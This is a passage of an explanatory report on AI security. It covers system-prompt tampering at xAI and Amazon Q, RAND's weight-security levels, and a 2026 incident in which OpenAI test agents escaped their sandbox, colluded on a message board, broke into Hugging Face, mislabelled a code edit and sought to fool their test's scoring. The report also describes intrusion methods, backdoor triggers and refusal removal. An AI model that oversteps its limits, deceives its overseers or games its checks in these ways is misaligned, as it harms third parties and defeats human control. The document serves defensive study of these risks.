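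The February change was much less visible. Grok left out certain sources when asked about misinformation, and an answer with a source missing looks normal. Users exposed the change by reading the prompt. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls the May incident comical but the suppression of criticism in February potentially more sinister. The group worries about subtler manipulation as more people get their information from chatbots.

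A rough calculation shows that monitoring can detect a small change in a chatbot's answers when the tester knows which question to check, but that random sampling can easily miss it. Suppose that 60 per cent of the chatbot's answers to a question about a politician mention a certain scandal, and that a new line in the prompt lowers this to 50 per cent. By the sample-size formula used earlier for PrisonBreak, a tester needs about 380 answers from before the change and 380 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. This takes little effort if the tester already suspects that question. But if one request in 10,000 concerns the politician, a random sample of 10,000 answers will contain about one relevant answer, too few to reveal the change.

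Even a clear difference in the answers would not reveal its cause. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as further training. A routine model update might also have had this effect.

Monitoring Amazon Q's answers would have shown nothing, because the call to the assistant failed. If the call had succeeded, the first unusual behaviour would have been deleting files. A limit on what the assistant could do without the user's consent would have been more useful, as long as the extension could not switch it off.

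### What approval, logs and published prompts can prove

xAI promised in May to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but it already had a review process. A written rule that two people must approve each change depends on everyone following it. If the software that delivers the prompt refuses any text without two approvals, a lone employee cannot skip the step. The record then proves that two accounts agreed to the change. It does not prove that two people read it, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed when one attacker used stolen tokens both to start and to approve a release. Nor does approval protect users if the company's leaders want the change.

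The same rule could have stopped the Amazon attacker, who had one token. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that strict protection of the main code, signed changes or short-lived credentials might have prevented the attack. However, the token Wiz obtained in its later test gave it administrator rights, so it could approve any proposal itself. The approval rule therefore works only if the credentials it restricts cannot be used to bypass it.

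A change log shows what the text was at a given time and which account altered it. Bargury could reconstruct the Amazon attack because an independent archive had kept records of GitHub activity that someone had since deleted from the repository. A log that the attacker or the company can edit is much weaker evidence. Even the archive recorded only account names, and Bargury could not determine whether a second account involved belonged to the attacker or to an innocent developer. A log does not prevent harm by itself, but it can make an unapproved change easy to find and reverse.

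When a company publishes its prompts, outsiders can check the text. In July 2025, Willison (2025) could follow xAI's corrections to Grok line by line, including an instruction not to trust third-party sources about Grok's own identity. But publishing a prompt does not prove that it is the one in use. That same month, after Grok had produced antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was not in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated its public repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service.

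Of eight large developers, only xAI and Anthropic were publishing system prompts in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not the service it sells to other developers, and Willison has found that they leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. AI Futures Project wants governments to consider making publication mandatory, and argues that a rule in any large market would force companies to be open everywhere. When xAI announced its plan to publish prompts, DiResta, who writes about online manipulation, warned that it could be "transparency theater". She also wants companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to news or an executive's decision, which would cover changes that never appear in a prompt.

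A provider could give stronger proof by including a fingerprint of the system prompt in a hardware attestation. Users could then compare the fingerprint with the published text and detect whether the provider had left out a line. Someone would still need to read the text and judge whether each instruction was acceptable.

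## The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

An intruder at a model host could reach the users of many products, while the attacker who planted text in Amazon Q could reach only the users of one. Hugging Face is such a host, a website where developers publish AI models and datasets for others to download. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stayed for more than two days. OpenAI had not intended them to attack anyone, and it discovered what they had done only a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

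### How one altered file could spread

A company that runs an open model often has its software download the files from Hugging Face by name. Unless the company has specified an exact version, the software downloads the current one. If a popular model had a million downloads a month and an intruder replaced its weights for four hours, about 5,600 downloads would deliver the altered file. Some would go to automated tests and others to live services. Developers who trained their own versions from the altered file would pass the change on. Servers that already had a copy would be safe until they next downloaded the model.

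Strangers can already upload harmful models under their own names, and the scan found 91 such models. A harmful file swapped in under a trusted developer's name is more dangerous because users have less reason to suspect it.

### How the agents got in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents used flaws in an internal software server to get out of the closed test environment and onto the internet.

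In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that normally block hacking requests. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days.

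The agents first took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. They then attacked the Hugging Face servers that open uploaded datasets for tasks such as showing visitors the first rows. One malicious dataset referred to a file on the server itself, so the server returned its own settings and credentials as if they were data. Another hid an instruction in its configuration, which the server evaluated as code, and this let the agents run their own commands.

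| Time (UTC), July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server opens a malicious dataset and returns its own settings |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server for the first time |
| 11 July, 20:18 | Agents obtain a key to the company's private network |
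| 12 July, 16:18 | Agents collect database credentials and dozens of keys for outside services |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code through the private network |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could recover |

By the end, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They had gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-level access to one cluster, and had downloaded four private source code repositories. They sent commands to the compromised servers through a public Hugging Face dataset that each server checked every five seconds. Such traffic looks much like ordinary use of the website.

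### Detection and containment

The language-model system that Hugging Face uses to sort security alerts first flagged the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

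Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. It closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed the police. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The disclosure of 16 July mentioned "several credentials", but OpenAI's later list includes keys to cloud accounts, source code, databases and Hugging Face's internal messaging.

Hugging Face's staff used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what the intruders had done. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have an open-weight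 model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity inside its own network. Its staff traced this to the ExploitGym agents and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which made it likely that both companies were investigating the same intruders. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

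OpenAI could have acted earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. After an alert on 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on the internal software server. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

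### Whether the agents altered public models

Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. It also said it had verified that its own published packages and container images were clean. "No evidence" is a weaker finding than "verified clean", and the disclosure did not describe how the company had checked the models.

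Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the account's summary. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. They also read technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

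OpenAI's report describes no change to a public model either, but the 14 tokens the agents found on 10 July allowed writing as well as reading, so the agents could probably have replaced files in those accounts. On 13 July an agent used stolen credentials to edit Hugging Face's private source code and proposed the edit as an official change. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent gave the edit a false, harmless-sounding description, as the Amazon Q attacker had done. The proposal triggered an automated job that ran the agent's code, but nobody accepted the change and it never reached the live website.

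Replacing public models would not have helped the agents with their test, and this may be the main reason they left the models alone. Criminals or a hostile government with the same access would have had much more reason to replace them. The public models were apparently not replaced, but this is therefore weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences would have protected them.

### Model files that can run code

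An intruder who replaces a model file can change the model's answers and, if the file format allows code, also run programs on the inference server. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, the Python module behind the ShadowMQ flaws. Loading a pickle file can run code contained in it with all the server's permissions. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such code by default, but users can switch off the protection.

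Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, avoids the problem by leaving out code. A file begins with the name, dimensions and numerical format of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. The model itself may still be untrustworthy, because a safetensors file can contain poisoned weights.

The format also protects only the weights. Many models come with Python files that prepare the data or define the model's structure, and users may run these without reading them. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face. According to *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Hugging Face Attack* (2026), its loader script installed a program that stole information from Windows computers. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that the same infrastructure had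 also been used to attack users of npm, an index of JavaScript packages. Journalists blamed a Chinese group called Silver Fox, but Tech Jacks Solutions calls the attribution unconfirmed.

The agents exploited a similar weakness in July, when Hugging Face's server executed text from a dataset's configuration. A service that opens strangers' files should do so on a machine that holds no valuable credentials, because it is hard to be sure none of them can run code.

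### What hashes and signatures prove

Users can check whether a file has changed by computing its cryptographic hash, the kind of digital fingerprint that attestation also relies on. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Even the smallest change gives a completely different result. In the usual text encoding, "h" and "H" differ by a single bit:

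| Content | Start of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba |
| Hello | 185f8db3 |

The same happens if one bit changes in a 16-gigabyte model file. An attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to make a different file with the same hash, which is more than any computer could carry out.

The check can fail if the hash appears on the same website as the file, because an intruder who controls the site can replace both. To solve this, the developer can digitally sign the hash with a private key that the host never receives, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder at the host can still replace the file but cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement. Users have to know which public key belongs to the developer, because the publisher of a fake model can sign it with their own key.

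Suppose a developer publishes a signed model and puts its hash on the download page. The table shows which check would reveal a problem in different situations.

| Situation | Hash on the download page | Developer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces only the model file | Finds it | Finds it |
| An intruder replaces the file and the hash | Misses it | Finds it |
| The file was already malicious when the developer signed it | Misses it | Misses it |
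| An intruder with the developer's stolen key replaces everything | Misses it | Misses it |
| Bit flips change the weights after the server has loaded them | Misses it | Misses it |

The OpenAI agents tried to exploit systems that identify software by name without checking its content. On OpenAI's internal software server, they stored their own container image under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received and run theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A machine that checked the image against a previously recorded hash of the trusted one would have rejected it.

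At Hugging Face, the agents also obtained material for signing access tokens, used it to forge a token, and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file with that token. The storage system accepted the token because its signature was valid, but a valid signature proves only that the signer had the key.

### Familiar methods at machine speed

Human intruders have long used exposed credentials and unknown software flaws, and moved from one system to the next. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that only the attack's speed and autonomy were new, and recommends familiar defences such as narrow access rights and short-lived credentials.

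The agents worked quickly. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them to Saturday 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. They also adapted as they went, whereas traditional malware usually follows fixed instructions, as Shivam notes in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*.

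The agents worked faster because they cooperated. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. On 11 July, agents obtained the credentials of Hugging Face's server, and these were on the board 26 minutes later. Hundreds of agents then stopped other work to join the attack.

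But speed did not matter at every step. The 14 access tokens were in a public dataset, where a person could also have found them. If Hugging Face or the tokens' owners had noticed and revoked them, the agents would have needed another way to upload their files.

### From a test of behaviour to a cyberattack

The agents were taking part in a model-level audit when they attacked Hugging Face. Their instructions told them to use one particular flaw for each task and warned that other methods would fail. But some tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

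To prove success in ExploitGym, an agent has to submit a secret code called a flag. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags. But they assumed that the scoring system would check their records and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way.

Investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. This explanation is more convincing, because many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. The agents broke into Hugging Face to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

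Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined it. At least one refused and described the uploads as malicious, according to an excerpt in the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

An audit of OpenAI's research model might have helped to prevent this break-in, but an audit of the models hosted on Hugging Face would not have. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks as training went on, and that successful attempts had sometimes been rewarded. An auditor with access to those records could have seen the tendency before July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (the model's pursuit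 of its intended goals) as of security.

The system around the model also affects its behaviour. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's software and system prompt. An attack could still happen when a service runs millions of tasks. The agents in the test ran without these safeguards, so Hugging Face was not protected by them.

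### Remedies and disputes since August

OpenAI has shut down the research model and is restricting internet access across its research systems. It has also extended the automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to detect in old records when one knows what to look for. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

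METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

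Wijk and colleagues had less access than that. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the extent of the damage at Hugging Face, and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not question the research model. They had six days to read more than a thousand very long records, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors. They still praise OpenAI for its openness and say that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong calls OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and argues for the kind of access that American investigators have after transport accidents.

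The length of the intrusion is also in dispute. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) dates its start to May and claims that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. OpenAI confirms that agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May and created a repository there, but it found no evidence of a link to the July break-in. The figure of a third goes beyond Hugging Face's July disclosure, which mentions only that the company rebuilt the compromised machines.

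Schneier asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, but that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The reader thinks the Act was not designed to cover recklessness.

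## What developers are asked to secure: RAND's security levels and the rules

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no reason to steal its public models, which anyone can download. A developer that keeps its weights secret has more to lose from a similar break-in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, sets out what such a developer would have to do to keep out thieves with different levels of skill and resources.

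The plan covers only theft, not tampering, outages, misuse of a model through its public interface, or models whose weights are already public. Some of the measures also make tampering harder, but that is not their purpose.

### What a thief gains

RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids these costs and pays only to run the model, which RAND puts at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

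Thieves can run a stolen model on their own machines without filters or monitoring, and nobody can cut off their access. They can also remove its refusals, for example with Ortho, which erases an internal refusal signal.

A stolen copy also makes the original easier to attack. PrisonBreak's search for useful bits requires a copy of the model or a closely related model, and outsiders have neither if the company trained its model from scratch and kept it secret. A thief could run that search and look for jailbreaks at leisure, then use the results against the developer's paying customers.

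A company cannot recall a copied file the way it can revoke a stolen password. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### How RAND grades attacks and attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, looked for real cases, and catalogued 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories. The routes range from exploiting software that nobody has updated to bribing employees and taking over the building by military force. Some are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs $180. Of the cases in earlier sections, the Triton flaws belong with vulnerabilities in machine-learning software, LiteLLM with attacks on outside code that a company builds into its own software, and TEE.fail with physical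 attacks on protected hardware.

Attackers fall into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable specialist, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced specialists, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups; also employees, who have fewer resources but better access |
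| OC4 | 100 specialists in various fields, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few most important operations |

The experts estimated how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed by each route against an average technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND used these scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should withstand attackers up to OC3. Defences against a route belong to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that route. Eight routes score 1 for the three weakest grades and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company concerned only with criminals can ignore them. RAND then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping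 defences.

The scores are approximate. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers, but much less about spies, physical intrusion and states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of major state operations never become public, so published cases cannot settle those disagreements.

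### Copying the weights over the network

Theft over the network shows how the levels build on each other. Suppose an intruder has entered the developer's network and wants to send out a copy of the weights. In 2024, some leading models already took up a terabyte or more. Without restrictions, sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours.

| Level | Main barriers | Who might still succeed |
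|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only certain groups of employees have access, and the system logs each use | Anyone who takes over one of their accounts |
| SL2 | The weights stay on servers, employees need a hardware key for access, and the company prevents copies that break these rules or regularly searches for them | An employee with access |
| SL3 | The company keeps a few central copies, and even authorised employees reach them only through interfaces that make copying difficult | Someone who finds an unknown flaw in an interface |
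| SL4 | Hardware limits how much data can leave, and simple special-purpose chips handle all requests | Someone who can continue the theft for years or get past the guards |
| SL5 | The weights sit on an isolated network or in a sealed module that cannot output them | Perhaps a leading state, in a top-priority operation |

At SL3, the developer can choose among three kinds of interface. The most restrictive offers only functions that the security team has approved, such as one that accepts text and returns text. Approval requires care, because even a function that returns a single weight could leak the model if someone called it a trillion times. A more flexible interface lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data can leave. The third option is an isolated network in a guarded room, where researchers can work freely but cannot bring in or take out electronic devices.

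A cap works because the weights are so large. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes per hour, about nine times as fast as a person can read, by its own estimate. But a thief does not need the whole file. Rounding each weight to four bits makes the file smaller with little loss of quality, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file. If E is the size of the useful part and r is the rate at which data can leave, the theft takes

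t = E / r

The table applies this to a one-terabyte file and to its useful tenth, for the limits given as examples.

| Limit | Data out per year | Whole file | Useful tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one-gigabit connection | 3.9 million GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| SL3: 400 kilobytes per hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: one researcher's quota of 1 GB per month | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
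| SL3: 50 such quotas | 600 GB | 1.7 years | 2 months |
| SL4: 5 per cent of the file per year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |

The quotas are a weak point. RAND suggests a maximum of about 50 accounts, but an attacker who controlled them all could copy the useful part in two months. Their combined quotas would also far exceed the total cap of 1 per cent of the weights per year that RAND gives as another example. A developer with a one-terabyte model would need smaller quotas or a joint cap on all accounts. SL4's 5 per cent limit is safer if the developer applies it to the useful tenth, because the theft then takes 20 years.

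The experts argued heatedly about caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that could be used without disrupting legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm it. The effect of a cap depends largely on how many machines share it. A cap of 50 gigabytes per year allows about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or 400 tokens per second at four bytes per token. If each answer appears at 50 tokens per second, that is enough for eight users at a time. A developer could serve more people from many machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, but an attacker who controlled several machines could take a different part of the weights from each.

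SL4 also relies on trusted execution environments, provided they withstand physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU versions did not, and TEE.fail later showed the same weakness in Intel and AMD server processors.

On the isolated network at SL5, several people must approve every transfer, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave in any form. A public chatbot cannot run on such a network, so SL5 instead requires a sealed module for it, modelled on the devices that protect the internet's most important encryption keys. The module would hold the weights and answer requests but would have no function for releasing them. In 2024, RAND knew of no such module.

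### Secrets that are too small for a cap

A cap on outgoing data does little to protect prompts. If a law firm's prompt and the attached documents take up ten kilobytes, an attacker could steal 40 such prompts every hour under the 400-kilobyte limit, and an access key is even smaller. A cap also does not stop incoming changes, such as an edit to a system prompt or the roughly 20 bit flips that remove a model's refusals.

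A company's research methods are also small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND scheme to these methods, or "algorithmic insights", which include new model designs, training techniques and ways to run models more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a stolen method can save a competitor a great deal of money.

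Stolen weights work immediately, but they are only one model, and newer ones will overtake it. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these could still sell the method to someone who has them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes. Six are specific to insights, including drawing information out of an employee in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much at a conference or a party. The experts also thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, including exposed credentials and tampered software packages. The LiteLLM attacks involved both.

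The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people, machines or documents hold all of it. The five insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, apply this more and more strictly. ISL1 and ISL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification and a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 would require isolated facilities, government-style background checks and restrictions on researchers' travel. AI tools can undermine the division, because a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show employees things they don't have permission to see.

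Companies can choose different levels for different secrets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Like the earlier scheme, this one is about confidentiality and covers tampering only where it could lead to a leak.

### What an outsider could check

RAND intended its levels partly as a supplement to developers' own safety policies. It cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, which tie the protection of a model to the danger it poses. Such policies often named the attackers that a model should be safe from, but according to RAND, in 2024 they still lacked concrete plans for the security measures. An outside inspector can test a promise to cap outgoing data or to have two people approve each change to sensitive code, but can hardly judge a promise to keep out criminal groups.

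RAND's security levels require companies to test their defenses, separately from any evaluation of the model. At SL2, an accredited outside firm must review the system and try to break in before the company may consider it secure. At SL3, a highly skilled outside team receives the source code and an employee's login so that it can also act as a disloyal insider. At SL4, the company also tries to steal its own weights, starting from the server that holds them. One method is to install a program there that continually tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet.

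Testers can do all this without prompting the model, so a developer could pass every test with a model that contains a backdoor.

The evidence about the companies' actual security is indirect. Many of the experts believed that companies had already introduced many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower insight levels. Both studies draw on expert opinion and written sources, and neither involved inspecting a company's systems.

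Stricter security can also hinder model-level audits. Popular software for studying a model's internals needs full access to the weights, which SL3 allows only on an isolated network. SL4 bars third parties from the weights. The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues propose would fit SL3, since outside auditors could run their tests in the guarded room or under a cap. At SL4, auditors would probably have to give their tests to the developer's staff and trust them to run the tests correctly.

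For the upper levels, RAND borrows from US government rules written for other purposes.

| Level | Government rules it draws on | Whom or what they were written for |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171, and the top level of a Defense Department certification that was unfinished in 2024 | Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Cloud services for federal agencies |
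| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information | Highly classified information |

These are rules for protecting information and the systems that hold it, and none of them includes a test of how a language model behaves. The security levels are voluntary. RAND stresses that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a developer can reach SL4 or SL5 without formal government approval.

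### The case for protecting models against tampering

Banerjee and Aarne, who proposed treating infrastructure security and audits as complements, argue that companies and governments neglect integrity. Companies already have a strong reason to prevent outages, which cost them revenue, and the RAND report offers a plan against theft. Banerjee and Aarne know of no comparable scheme for integrity that maps the attacks and grades the defences.

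The measures against theft fill part of this gap, as the table shows.

| Measure against theft | Level | Effect on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent comparison of security software with a protected reference copy | SL3 | Can reveal altered code, and a developer could extend it to other parts of the served system |
| Approval of sensitive code changes by two people | SL3 | Stops an attacker with one account, but covers system prompts only if the developer includes them |
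| Machines that no other organisation uses | SL3 | Removes the neighbouring customer that GPUHammer needs |
| A wait of at least 24 hours before a change to code that handles the weights | SL4 | Gives colleagues time to notice and block it |
| Caps on outgoing data | SL3 and SL4 | None |

A waiting period helps only if someone looks at the change during that time, and at Amazon even four days were not enough. The levels also include no regular check of the weights in a running server's memory, where a bit flip would appear.

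To close the gap, Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary technical guidance for protecting AI systems throughout their development. They also want teams from the US intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure, and private security companies to test leading models by trying to poison them. They propose a new centre under the Department of Homeland Security where developers and agencies could exchange information about attacks.

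How urgent this is depends on how dangerous hidden behaviours are, and Banerjee, one of the two authors, expressed doubts about that in an earlier blog post. Banerjee writes that a backdoor that reacts to many situations would quite plausibly be found in testing before release. One that reacts only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects few victims. Banerjee worries more about future models that could pursue an attacker's interests on their own and pass this loyalty on to their successors.

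The two texts also differ on their best-known real case. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which created a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote. In the earlier post, Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories, and described an accident involving Grok 4 instead. Grok had trained on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and the prompt "!Pliny" alone could then switch off its safety rules. In both versions the text came from public websites, so stronger protection of the company's servers would not have kept it out. The case supports better checks of training data more than it supports higher security levels.

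Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack a model's integrity and insiders moderately likely. They do not expect many such attacks from ordinary criminals, who can earn more by stealing data. The cases in earlier sections partly fit this view. The LiteLLM attackers sought credentials, and xAI said its own staff changed Grok's prompt. The Amazon Q attacker claimed to be making a point about poor security. None of these tampering cases has a known link to a state, though a state would have tried harder to stay hidden.

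Executives differ from other insiders because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. RAND addresses this risk at SL4, where employees should know how to go outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for example to the FBI if a senior manager is involved.

### What higher levels cost

At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is more. At SL4, it needs about 100 people and the power to veto products. Standard cloud services probably could not meet SL4, and popular machine-learning software would probably fail the required review because it depends on so many other packages. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. If the system fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault, even if this prolongs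 the outage for customers.

The experts disagreed particularly about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered so few unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise at SL3 varies the limit by type of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code under a cap, up to 50 may work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

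Protection against tampering has similar drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their measures would slow companies down. Dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams makes the filters harder for an insider to evade, but they may get worse, and a few people end up with most of the knowledge. A full record of every training step would let investigators trace tampering, but would probably need more storage than is practical.

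### Whether a company can keep out a leading state

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. It did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with the products and practices then available. Some of the experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

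The levels deal with unknown flaws by requiring independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker gets through any one layer with probability q, the chance of getting through all k layers is

qᵏ

With q = 20 per cent, an illustrative value, this is 4 per cent for two layers, 0.16 per cent for four and about 0.0003 per cent for eight. But the layers may share a weakness, such as an administrator who controls several of them. If c is the probability that one weakness opens all the layers at once, the attacker's chance becomes

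c + (1 − c)qᵏ

With c = 1 per cent, it is about 5 per cent for two layers, 1.2 per cent for four and 1 per cent for eight. The last four layers add almost nothing, so the company would do better to look for the shared weakness. In the October attack on LiteLLM, for example, the attacker needed only one unrevoked key to defeat the two-person rule for releases.

States can also try repeatedly. The most capable can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If ten of these targeted the same company, each with an independent 1.2 per cent chance of success, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

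These estimates assume a foreign attacker. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to defend against their own country's intelligence services if those services use state power at home. The government could order a company to cooperate or send officers into its data centre.

Doubts about SL5 are a weak argument against the lower levels. The known attackers described in earlier sections include employees, a criminal group and a lone hacker, and SL3 should withstand all of these. States may also have carried out attacks that their victims never noticed, but a company that cannot stop a criminal group will not stop a state either.

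### Models with public weights

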